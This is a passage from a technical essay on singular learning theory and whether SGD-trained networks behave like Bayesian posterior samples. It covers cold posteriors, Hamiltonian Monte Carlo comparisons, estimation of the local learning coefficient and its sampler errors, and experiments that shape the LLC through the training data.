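Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different images were nearly independent, both for SGD and for the Gaussian process. The probability of a whole labeling is then roughly a product of 100 probabilities, most of them close to 0 or 1. If all the mistakes fell on ten difficult images, those images could produce 1,024 labelings, and all 1,024 probabilities would agree if the ten error rates did. The experiment therefore shows that SGD and the posterior misclassify the same images at about the same rates,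 but it is weaker evidence that they agree on the function as a whole.

Larger test sets would provide a more demanding test, but doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed. If a million runs suffice for 100 images, 200 images would take about a trillion. Functions with many errors are so improbable that neither method sampled them, so Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture that SGD gives them the same tiny probabilities as the posterior does. This comparison also cannot be applied directly to language models, because their training usually stops long before they predict every training token correctly.

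Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, ran an earlier test on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one binary output. All 128 input combinations can be listed, and the network can express almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions. When they drew up to 10¹⁰ random sets of weights, the r-th most frequent function had a probability of about 1/(89r). The most frequent function came up about once in 89 draws, whereas a uniform distribution would give each function a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The frequent functions were all simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could shorten their lists of outputs.

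They then trained the network on 118 of the 128 inputs, which left 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions that fit each training set. Averaged over many training sets, how often training found a function was close to its probability under the Gaussian process, with some scatter. But they trained with Adam and a version of SGD that picks badly classified examples more often, because plain SGD did not reach zero error on this task. The match was also good only for some priors. It was good when the weights had a prior standard deviation of 10 (before scaling by layer width) and much worse when they had 1. This choice of prior is hard to justify independently, since the weights of SGD-trained networks in their other experiments had a much smaller variance than the prior they used.

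### Posteriors of real networks

The Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks. For a network of ordinary width, one has to sample the weights, and two large studies that did this got conflicting results about how well the posterior predicts.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the weights of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier trained on IMDb reviews. Their sampler adds noise to SGD with momentum, much as SGLD adds it to plain SGD. For the ResNet, they averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks. At β = 1, this average predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD, which was 92.2 per cent accurate. The average improved markedly when they lowered the temperature 1/β below 0.1, and it beat SGD even at 10⁻⁴. For the text classifier, the best temperatures were between about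 0.01 and 0.2. They named this improvement at temperatures below 1 the cold posterior effect.

Taken at face value, the ResNet result means that SGD does not sample functions from that posterior. The cross-entropy of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average cross-entropy of the individual predictions. If the averaged prediction of the posterior samples does worse than an SGD-trained network, the individual samples must do at least as badly on average.

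Wenzel and colleagues checked several possible causes of the effect. On small networks with data drawn from the model itself, where β = 1 must be best on average, their sampler agreed with a more exact one and β = 1 was best. Changing the batch size from 32 to 256 did not remove the effect on the ResNet. They suspected the prior more, because a ResNet with weights drawn from it tended to assign nearly all images to the same few classes. But none of the other prior variances they tried removed the effect, and in fully connected networks the best temperature fell as the network grew.

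Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). This method treats the weights as the position of a particle moving over the log-posterior surface. It computes every force from the full training set, so there is no minibatch noise, and then accepts or rejects the end point to correct for the finite step size. If it runs long enough, it samples the exact posterior. For a ResNet-20 on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, each proposal took 70,248 gradient evaluations. Three chains yielded 720 samples and took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of SGD.

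At β = 1, the average over these samples had higher accuracy and likelihood than a single SGD-trained network. It also beat a deep ensemble, the average of 50 networks trained separately with SGD. The same held on CIFAR-100 and IMDb. The chains had not fully converged in weight space, and the distributions of some weights differed greatly between chains. Their predictions agreed much better. A standard test that compares the spread between chains with the spread within them showed no serious disagreement for 91 per cent of the class probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on IMDb.

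A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks from separate SGD runs. If those networks were posterior samples, an average over 50 of them would give the same predictions as an average over 50 HMC samples, apart from sampling error. Izmailov and colleagues report that the two give distinct predictions. Deep ensembles came about as close to HMC as standard SGLD did, and closer than standard variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior. SGD therefore approximates the posterior's predictions about as well as a common approximate sampler does.

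The difference was clearest on corrupted images, such as noisy ones, where HMC was the least accurate of the methods tested. At high levels of corruption, a single SGD-trained network beat the average of all the HMC samples. So two methods can both do well on ordinary test images while computing quite different functions on other images. Mingard and colleagues define a function only on ordinary test images, so their definition does not capture this difference.

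### Why cooling helps

Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. When they ran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Augmented copies carry some extra information, so a posterior that counts each original image only once gives the data too little weight. Lowering the temperature increases that weight.

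This does not explain the result on film reviews, where Wenzel and colleagues' likelihood had none of these complications. With HMC, β = 1 performed best on the same task, but the prior variance was 1/40 instead of 1. Both the prior and the sampler changed, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of them mattered.

Later work found no single cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduces the effect with any one of the three factors in its title. Curation matters because builders of data sets often discard examples with unclear labels. Suppose an image enters the data set only if k people independently choose the same label. If the model gives that label probability p, all k people choose it with probability p^k, so the correct likelihood is the usual one raised to the power k. An ordinary posterior then underweights the data by a factor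 of k. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect and that the conditions that produce it are hard to identify.

### Is SGD itself a cold posterior?

Cold posteriors have β above 1, whereas SLT researchers estimate λ at β = 1/log n, which is about 0.09 for 50,000 examples. These experiments temper the prior as well as the likelihood, so a temperature of 0.01 makes the standard deviation of a Gaussian prior ten times smaller.

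SGD has no single temperature to compare with these. Matching its stationary variance to a tempered posterior's along one Hessian eigenvector gives, with momentum,

β_i = 2μS/(nηC_ii)

where C_ii is the noise variance in that direction and 1 − μ is the fraction of each step that momentum carries over. Wenzel and colleagues trained their SGD baseline with η = 0.1, S = 128, μ = 0.1 and n = 50,000, for which β_i is about 0.005/C_ii. SGD at this learning rate is hotter than the Bayesian posterior in directions with a noise variance above 0.005 and colder in the others. If C is close to H, it is hot in steep directions and cold in flat ones.

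The schedule then lowered the learning rate by a factor of 2,000, which raises β_i to about 10/C_ii in any direction that has time to adjust. By the end, SGD is colder than the posterior in all directions with a noise variance below 10. This fits the finding that cold posteriors predict about as well as SGD or better, though not precisely, because flat directions do not adjust in time.

The temperatures Wenzel and colleagues report also leave out minibatch noise. If we ignore their preconditioner, then at their initial step size and a nominal temperature of 10⁻⁴, minibatch noise exceeds the injected noise in every direction where C_ii is above about 10⁻⁷. Without the preconditioner and the varying step size, their algorithm at temperature zero is SGD with momentum. Their coldest "posteriors" may therefore be close to ensembles of SGD iterates. They call minibatch noise an additional heat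 source and suggest that its uneven shape might help generalisation.

### Taking SGD away

One can test whether the preference for certain functions comes from SGD or from the architecture by replacing SGD. The cleanest replacement is to draw random weights until a draw fits the training set. This uses no gradients, so any tendency to generalise must come from the architecture and the distribution the weights are drawn from.

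For realistic training sets, nobody can carry this out directly. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(D) with a Gaussian process, and for a convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST images with two classes, their results imply a value of around 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. That is tiny, but random coin flips would reproduce the labels with a probability of only 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. A theorem from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of randomly drawn classifiers, turns this advantage into a guarantee. With m examples, random weights that fit them all have an average error ε that satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

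−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(D)) + ln(2m/δ)]/(m − 1)

For this network the bound was 13.4 per cent, so random weights that fit the data would generalise even without SGD. SGD-trained networks had an error of 2.3 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the bound was 48.5 per cent, barely better than guessing between two classes, and the actual error was 32 per cent. The architecture is therefore enough for some generalisation on easy data, but the bound is too loose to rule out a contribution from SGD.

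Full-batch gradient descent trains on the whole data set at every step, which removes the minibatch noise. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which it came within a few per cent of SGD's accuracy. So minibatch noise is not the main reason networks generalise, though gradient descent itself might still favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

For linear regression, full-batch training can sample the posterior exactly. Suppose a model has two weights with independent standard Gaussian initial values, and one training example requires w₁ + w₂ = 2. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so it moves their sum to 2 and leaves w₁ − w₂ at its random initial value. The noise-free posterior under the same Gaussian prior also fixes the sum at 2 and leaves the distribution of the difference unchanged. Each run therefore ends at an exact posterior sample, and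 all the randomness comes from the initial weights. The argument works for any linear model with an exact fit, but it doesn't extend to networks whose features change during training.

However, similar accuracy does not guarantee similar functions. Mingard and colleagues also compared SGD with the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent on an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Its average error on MNIST was 1.69 per cent, between the Gaussian process at 1.61 and SGD at 1.88. But in ten million samples it produced none of the functions in a set that made up about a third of the SGD runs and more than a fifth of the posterior samples.

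HMC is the strongest test on a realistic network because it involves neither minibatch noise nor the path that training takes. Its good accuracy on CIFAR-10 shows that the architecture and a simple Gaussian prior are enough for a network to generalise well. The initial weights also seem to matter less than one might suspect. Wenzel and colleagues trained a ResNet with SGD, ran their sampler for 500 epochs and then returned to SGD, which recovered the original accuracy. But SGD-trained networks were more accurate than HMC on corrupted images, so the training method still affects what the network computes.

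### A stationary distribution over functions

SGD's predictions can fluctuate more along some directions in weight space than others. In linear regression with label noise of variance 1, C = H and SGD's weights have variance T/2 in every direction. Moving the weights a distance r along a direction of curvature h changes the predictions by r√h, in root mean square over the data. The variance of the predictions along that direction is therefore hT/2 under SGD, whereas under the posterior it is 1/n in every direction.

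In the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 100 and n = 1,000, the posterior gives both directions a prediction variance of 10⁻³. SGD at the best learning rate gives 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the direction with curvature 1 and 2 × 10⁻³ in the direction with curvature 100. The totals agree, so a test of the overall spread of the predictions would detect no difference.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, build a general theory around this unevenness. They write e for the difference between the network's function and the target, and J for the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. For squared error, gradient descent with very small steps obeys

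de/dt = −Me, with M = JJᵀ

so the network corrects errors fastest along the directions where M has large eigenvalues. If training noise has equal strength for every output, it gives each function a weight proportional to exp(−eᵀM⁻¹e/(2σ²)), where σ² is the strength of the noise. As in the regression example, predictions fluctuate most in the directions that the network learns fastest. A posterior would weight the functions by exp(−nβL_n), in which M does not appear.

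The theory multiplies this weight by the volume of weight settings that compute each function, which plays the part of P(f) in Mingard and colleagues' formula. A matrix B describes how sharply the logarithm of this volume curves as the function changes in different directions. Since M itself evolves during training, the theory also asks which M is most probable, and finds that noise favours a small value of

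log det(M⁻¹ + B)

Suppose M has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and B has eigenvalues 1 and 3 along the same two directions. If the larger eigenvalue of M is paired with the smaller eigenvalue of B, the determinant is 1.25 × 4 = 5. The other pairing gives 3.25 × 2 = 6.5. Noise therefore pushes the network to learn fastest in the directions where changing the function reduces the volume only slightly. For ReLU networks, under some statistical assumptions, these are the smooth directions.

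This preference would come from SGD and add to any that the architecture already has. It grows with the noise and vanishes without it, so it cannot explain why full-batch training generalises. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumption about the noise holds for only some kinds of training. It is accurate when each step uses fresh data with label noise much larger than the network's errors. Ordinary minibatch noise on a fixed training set is stronger for examples with larger errors and has no effect in many directions of function space.

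## Which of Watanabe's theorems apply to an SGD-trained network?

Watanabe's results about the shape of the loss near a minimum apply regardless of how training reached that minimum. His results about where learning ends up, and how well the learned model predicts, are about the posterior, so they apply to SGD only with further assumptions. The best known of these results is that the generalisation error is λ/n. It would not describe an ordinary network even if SGD sampled the posterior perfectly, because it is about predictions averaged over many weight settings, and a training run produces only one setting.

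### Theorem by theorem

The free energy formula, nL_n(w0) + λ log n to leading order, approximates an integral over weights, so it holds whether or not a network is trained. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) restricts the integral to a small ball around a local minimum w* of the expected loss and gets the same formula, with the local learning coefficient of w* in place of λ. The formula therefore applies at a minimum that SGD found. Its conditions concern only the model, the prior and the data. One condition, which Furman and Lau state, is that all weights with the lowest expected loss give the same predictions. This is automatic if the model contains the distribution that generated the data.

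The posterior's concentration on small λ follows from comparing the free energies of different regions. To predict where SGD ends, we must also assume that its endpoints are distributed over those regions roughly as the posterior is. That assumption fails badly in the earlier example of two wells with the same shape and depth, where the posterior divides its mass equally but SGD's stationary distribution favours the less noisy well by 210 to 1.

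The generalisation theorem, as Levine states it, gives an expected excess loss of λ/n on new data for the predictor that averages p(x | w) over the whole posterior. A single posterior draw has a higher expected loss. In a regular, well-specified model with d weights, the maximum-likelihood estimate differs from the true weights by a random error with covariance (nH)⁻¹, and drawing from the posterior around that estimate adds a second error with the same covariance. The draw's expected excess loss is therefore d/n, which is twice λ/n because λ = d/2 in such a model.

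Watanabe's general formula for the excess loss of a single draw from a tempered posterior is (λ/β + ν)/n. The constant ν, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the probabilities of the training examples vary across posterior draws. In the regular case, λ and ν both equal d/2, so the excess loss would be 13d/n at β = 0.04, the value found earlier for SGD with isotropic noise on 50,000 examples.

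Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates the averaged predictor's loss on new data without a test set. It adds a penalty to the predictor's training loss, equal to the posterior variance of log p(x_i | w) averaged over the training examples. Computing this variance from SGD iterates instead makes the penalty depend on the learning rate. In a regular, well-specified model, the penalty is then (T/2) Tr H. At Mandt and colleagues' optimal learning rate, this equals d/n, the true gap between test and training loss. At twice that rate, the penalty doubles, but the true gap is still about d/n.

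The widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) is the average of nL_n(w) over the tempered posterior with β = 1/log n. Watanabe proved in 2013 that its leading terms match those of the free energy. Computing it requires samples from that tempered posterior, but a separate sampler can draw them after training.

Watanabe also analysed two methods that return a single point, as SGD does: maximum likelihood, and maximum a posteriori (MAP), which maximises the posterior density. Their expected excess loss has the form μ/n, but μ need not equal λ. Maximum likelihood returns the weights that best fit the noise in the sample, so μ depends on how many different ways the model can fit noise and not on the volume of good weights, which determines λ.

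The earlier one-weight model with output w^k and a correct output of 0 shows the difference. For k = 3 and label noise of variance 1, λ is 1/6 and the averaged predictor has an excess loss of 1/(6n). Maximum likelihood sets w³ equal to the average label error ε̄, so its excess loss is ½ε̄². This averages 1/(2n), the same as for a model with output w.

Gradient descent with small steps gives a third answer. If w starts with the same sign as ε̄, w reaches the maximum-likelihood value. Otherwise it stalls at w = 0, where the gradient vanishes and the excess loss is zero. If both signs are equally likely, the average excess loss is 1/(4n). Neither theorem predicts this value, because it depends on where training starts.

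| Result | Statement | What it averages over | Must the endpoint be a posterior draw? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy formula | F_n ≈ nL_n(w0) + λ log n | All weights in a region | No |
| Concentration | At equal loss, regions with smaller λ gain posterior mass as n grows | All weights in each region | Yes, if it is to predict where training ends |
| Bayes generalisation error | Excess loss ≈ λ/n | Predictions of the whole posterior, and data sets | Yes, and a single draw is not enough |
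| WAIC | Training loss plus posterior variance estimates the loss on new data | The whole posterior | Yes, and it takes many draws |
| WBIC | The average of nL_n at β = 1/log n ≈ F_n | The tempered posterior at that β | No, a separate sampler can supply the draws |
| Maximum-likelihood and MAP errors | Excess loss ≈ μ/n, with μ different from λ in general | Data sets | No, but it must be the global optimum |

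The last row rarely applies to networks. A classifier that separates its training data perfectly has no maximum-likelihood weights, because larger weights always raise the likelihood. Most training runs also stop before reaching any optimum.

### What λ means at an endpoint

The definition of λ involves only the volume of low-loss weights near a point, not a temperature or a sampling method. λ therefore has a value at any minimum of the expected loss, including one where an SGD run stopped.

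The value does depend on the size of the neighbourhood. As Hennick and De Baerdemacker note, the coefficient of a region is the smallest LLC of any point in it. In the valley described earlier, a ball around the point (0, 1) has a coefficient of 1/2 if it is small and 1/3 if it includes the origin, which is more degenerate.

A small λ at the endpoint doesn't imply that SGD went there because λ was small. In Corlouer and Macé's experiments, a run's endpoint depended on its starting basin, the curvature of the minima and where the gradient noise vanished.

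A small λ also doesn't imply a simple function. Furman and Lau construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 and output w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the data come from f₁, the best weight is 1, the loss near it is quadratic and λ is 1/2. If the data come from f₂, the best weight is 0, the loss near it rises as w¹⁶ and λ is 1/16. The lookup table is therefore easier to learn by Bayesian inference than the simple function. Furman and Lau conclude that a bias towards small λ can't by itself explain why networks tend to learn simple functions, though they think small λ and simplicity may be correlated in real networks.

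### A posterior around the endpoint

To measure λ in a real network, researchers build a new posterior around the trained weights w*. Its density is proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where the second term is a Gaussian prior that keeps samples near w*, more tightly if γ is larger. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, call this the local Bayesian model of w*. The construction doesn't assume that SGD sampled a posterior. SGD only supplies w*, and a separate sampler, usually SGLD, explores the surroundings. To target this density, each SGLD step injects noise of variance 2η/(nβ) and also moves the weights towards w* by a fraction ηγ/(nβ) of their distance from it. From the samples, Lau and colleagues estimate

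λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n

where E is the average over samples. If small random changes to the weights barely raise the loss, λ̂ is small.

A one-weight example shows why the formula works. Suppose the loss is w^(2k) and γ is negligible. Under the density exp(−nβw^(2k)), the average of nβw^(2k) is exactly 1/(2k), which is λ. In this example, the result is the same for any β.

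The choice β = 1/log n matters because the training loss differs from the expected loss. If w* is the minimum of the expected loss, the same calculation at a fixed β, with the sample's random error included, gives λ − βν. In a regular, well-specified model at β = 1, this estimate is zero. With β = 1/log n, the error βν becomes ν/log n, which slowly vanishes as n grows. If ν equals λ, the estimate is about 9 per cent too low at 50,000 examples.

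In practice w* comes from the training data, so λ̂ uses the same data twice. Lau and colleagues worried about this but found no harm in their experiments. In a regular model the reuse helps, because the estimate is d/2 without the ν/log n error when w* minimizes the training loss.

The estimator requires w* to be a local minimum. If the loss slopes downward from w*, the samples move to lower losses and λ̂ can become negative. A direction with slope g and no curvature contributes −(nβg)²/γ to λ̂. For 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,600, so with γ = 100, a slope of 0.01 lowers λ̂ by about 21.

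SGD at a constant learning rate doesn't stop exactly at a minimum either. In the quadratic approximation, its final loss exceeds the minimum by T Tr C/4 on average, which lowers λ̂ by nβT Tr C/4. With T = 0.001 and Tr C = 10, the reduction is about 12. Lowering the learning rate before measuring λ̂ reduces this error.

### Errors from the sampler

Minibatch noise in SGLD raises λ̂ because it spreads the samples too widely. Near a quadratic minimum the excess is also nβT Tr C/4, where T here is the sampler's learning rate over batch size. If the sampler uses the same T as the last part of training, this error and the one from the noisy endpoint cancel on average. They may not cancel in a single run, because the loss at its endpoint may be unusually high or low.

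Large steps also raise λ̂. A direction with curvature h should contribute ½ to the estimate, but at learning rate η it contributes ½/(1 − ηh/2), which is 1 when ηh = 1. The estimate diverges as ηh approaches 2.

Short chains lower λ̂. The sampler starts at w*, and after k steps a direction of curvature h contributes only ½(1 − exp(−2ηhk)) instead of ½. With η = 0.001 and 5,000 steps, a direction of curvature 0.01 contributes about a tenth of what it should. It therefore counts as almost flat in the estimate, although the loss is quadratic along it.

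The Gaussian prior has a similar effect even in an infinitely long chain. It reduces the contribution of each direction to

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

With γ = 100 and 50,000 examples, a direction with curvature below about 0.02 contributes less than half its full amount to λ̂. λ̂ therefore measures flatness at the scale of loss that the samples reach, while λ describes the limit as that scale goes to zero. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes the compromise in choosing γ so that the samples cover the area around the minimum without reaching other minima.

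Furman and Lau recommend watching the loss during sampling and discarding the steps before it levels off. Even a long, slow rise in the loss can mean that the estimate is much too low. To choose the step size, they borrow a diagnostic from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which accepts or rejects each step to correct numerical errors. They compute the acceptance probability without rejecting any steps, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticises SGLD for needing many epochs to equilibrate and for its ad hoc prior, and proposes measuring local volume directly from a small number of samples.

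### Tests against known values

Furman and Lau first compared SGLD with MALA using full gradients, on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The two methods gave nearly the same λ̂ on data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster. But both used the same small step size and started from the same weights, so the comparison could miss errors they share, such as those from short chains or the Gaussian prior.

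Estimates of λ can be checked against true values in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row without any nonlinearity. A 2024 theorem by Miki Aoyagi gives λ for these networks exactly. The estimates matched the exact values for networks of up to 100 million weights, and still did when SGD had to find the minimum first. In randomly generated examples, λ tends to fall as layers are added, even though the number of weights rises.

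However, Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all the best weights. Furman and Lau measured λ̂ at randomly chosen best weights, where the true λ can be larger. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) removed this ambiguity by constructing weights whose LLC they could calculate exactly. They compared five samplers at the most degenerate minima of networks with up to 100 million weights, and at less degenerate minima of networks with about 10,000 weights.

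Every sampler got the average right at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's runs diverged at the step sizes where it did so. SGLD consistently underestimated λ at the most degenerate minima and was accurate at the others. Versions that rescale each weight's step, as RMSProp and Adam do, worked over a wider range of step sizes and ranked minima by λ more reliably, but they overestimated λ at the less degenerate minima.

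An error that depends on degeneracy can exaggerate or hide the differences between minima that λ̂ is meant to detect. For example, if SGLD underestimates λ mainly at the most degenerate points, it overstates how much lower λ is there.

No theorem explains why the samplers work this well. Watanabe's proof for λ̂ requires weights confined to a bounded region, which a Gaussian prior doesn't guarantee. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the usual convergence guarantees for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and that deep linear networks exceed it. With the loss w⁴, for example, the gradient is 4w³, so at η = 0.01 any step from beyond |w| ≈ 7.1 lands even further from zero, and the chain diverges. Successful chains don't get that far during the experiment.

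For nonlinear networks nobody knows the true λ, so researchers can only check whether estimates are consistent. When Hitchcock and Hoogland tracked individual attention heads in a four-layer language model over training, the RMSProp version of SGLD gave consistent curves. Plain SGLD did not, and it could return plausible but wrong values without warning.

Symmetry also makes λ harder to estimate in practice. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network leaves λ unchanged, but to keep the estimate λ̂ constant while varying the scale over eight orders of magnitude, Furman and Lau had to adjust the sampler's step sizes by hand to the known scale of each layer.

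### Does the estimate follow the stages of training?

In several small models, λ̂ changes when the network acquires a new ability. Furman and Lau tracked a modified version of it while SGD trained deep linear networks from small initial weights. Such networks stay near one saddle point of the loss for a while, then drop quickly to the next, where they represent a matrix of higher rank. λ̂ rose each time the loss fell. The loss curve already shows the transitions in these networks, so λ̂ adds no information, but Furman and Lau point to other work in which λ̂ revealed changes that didn't show in the loss.

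λ has no standard definition at a saddle point. Some nearby weights have a lower loss, so the volume of weights with a loss at most ε higher than the saddle's doesn't shrink to zero as ε does. Levine leaves finding a replacement as an open problem, and suggests measuring the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. But around any saddle, a surface with the same loss as the saddle separates weights with higher loss from those with lower loss, and the volume near this surface shrinks no faster than ε. The exponent of Levine's volume is therefore at most 1, however large the network, so it cannot track complexity the way λ does.

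Lau and colleagues instead studied networks at the end of training. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, cites this work as evidence that the LLC can distinguish models with similar training losses.

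λ̂ can fall without any change in λ, so this result is consistent with noisier SGD preferring more degenerate minima but doesn't establish it. A high learning rate makes sharp minima unstable, so the surviving minima have lower curvature. With the values used above, reducing a direction's curvature from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers its contribution to λ̂ by about a third. Its contribution to λ is still 1/2, because the loss remains quadratic in that direction. Lau and colleagues treat the ResNet values only as relative comparisons, because the true λ is unknown.

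Correlations of this kind show that training changes the local geometry of the loss and that λ̂ is useful for detecting the change. They would appear even if SGD's choice of minimum were unrelated to free energy, because the local posterior can be sampled at any checkpoint.

### Changing λ through the training data

Interventions are a better test of whether λ influences the outcome. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, using data on which two rules gave the same answers. One rule checks that the brackets are properly nested, while the other checks only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. To see which rule a network has learned, one can test it on sequences that the rules classify differently, where a network that checks nesting has an accuracy near 1 and one that only counts has an accuracy near 0.

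They estimated how each training example affects the LLC of each solution, and used this to design two modified data sets. Both rules still fitted all the examples. They then trained 100 networks on each data set:

| Training data | Effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on the revealing sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" sequences | Raised it for the nesting solution | 0.004 |
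| Extra "almost equal" sequences | Lowered it, mostly for the nesting solution | 0.497 |

Both shifts in accuracy are consistent with a preference for the solution with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet intended the third data set to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but it didn't work as designed. They suggest that their method, which assumes tiny changes to the data, breaks down for larger ones.

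The results on the original data are harder to reconcile with posterior sampling. Most networks counted and a minority checked nesting. If the nesting solution held about 30 per cent of the posterior with 100,000 examples, the two values of λ could differ by only about 0.07, ignoring the bounded terms in the free energy and any difference in loss. A larger difference would put almost all of the posterior on one solution. SGD seems to respond to changes in λ in the right direction, but this doesn't show that it follows the posterior odds.

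The added examples also change the gradients throughout training. Almost-nested sequences are hard for a network that checks nesting, so they could steer early training towards counting, regardless of λ at the end of training. Two solutions can also classify every example correctly and still have different cross-entropy losses. With 100,000 examples, a difference of about 0.0001 in loss outweighs a difference of 1 in λ.

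Wang and Murfet's other experiment concerns induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue a sequence by copying what followed the same word earlier. They identified the tokens that matter most to these heads and changed how heavily those tokens were weighted in the loss of a model with 3 million parameters. Induction heads hardly formed when the weight was zero, and formed earlier and more often when it was four. This supports their method for finding relevant data, but almost any theory of learning implies that a network won't learn to predict tokens left out of its loss.

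Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues made a similar prediction for a transformer that learned to generate grid patterns whose occupied sites connect the bottom to the top. Samples from the local posterior suggested that the transformer would learn this connection best from patterns with fewer occupied sites. When they retrained it with more such patterns, it learned faster. A local posterior can thus help researchers choose training data even if SGD doesn't sample from any posterior.

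### Positions on applying the theory to SGD

Daniel Murfet and his collaborators have two reasons for applying SLT to trained networks. The first is that a network's internal structure affects how the loss responds to small changes in its weights, so a local posterior can reveal that structure. This requires only that the sampler works near the endpoint. The second is that SGD tends to find solutions that the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet say this "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and cite their own experiments and those of Mingard and colleagues as support. Furman and Lau also suspect that λ influences what SGD learns, but note that the proof covers only Bayesian learning.

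Levine calls it "a central open question" whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. He adds that SGD and Bayesian learning are closer than they appear, because Khan and Rue derived SGD and many other optimisers as approximations of a single Bayesian update rule. They obtain gradient descent by moving the centre of a Gaussian whose width stays fixed. This gives a Bayesian interpretation of the path the weights take, but doesn't imply that the endpoints are distributed like a posterior.

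Joar Skalse, a co-author of the Mingard study, raised a different objection in his 2023 post *My criticism of singular learning theory*. He doubts that the theory explains why networks generalise, even for Bayesian learning, so his objection would stand even if SGD sampled the posterior exactly. The theorems describe the limit of large data sets, but the puzzle is why networks do well with limited data. A preference for small λ also helps only if the functions with small λ resemble those we want to learn, as Furman and Lau's lookup-table example illustrates.

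Other work assumes the equivalence. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* treats SGD's stationary distribution as a tempered posterior, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker derive a similar form after replacing the noise covariance with a single number. If the assumption fails, the values of λ for the competing solutions remain valid, and so does any measured change in λ̂ when a network starts to generalise. But it no longer follows that the network generalises because the new solution has a lower free energy. Uneven noise can favour a different solution, and even if the stationary distribution has the right form, a run may end long before it crosses the barrier between the two solutions.
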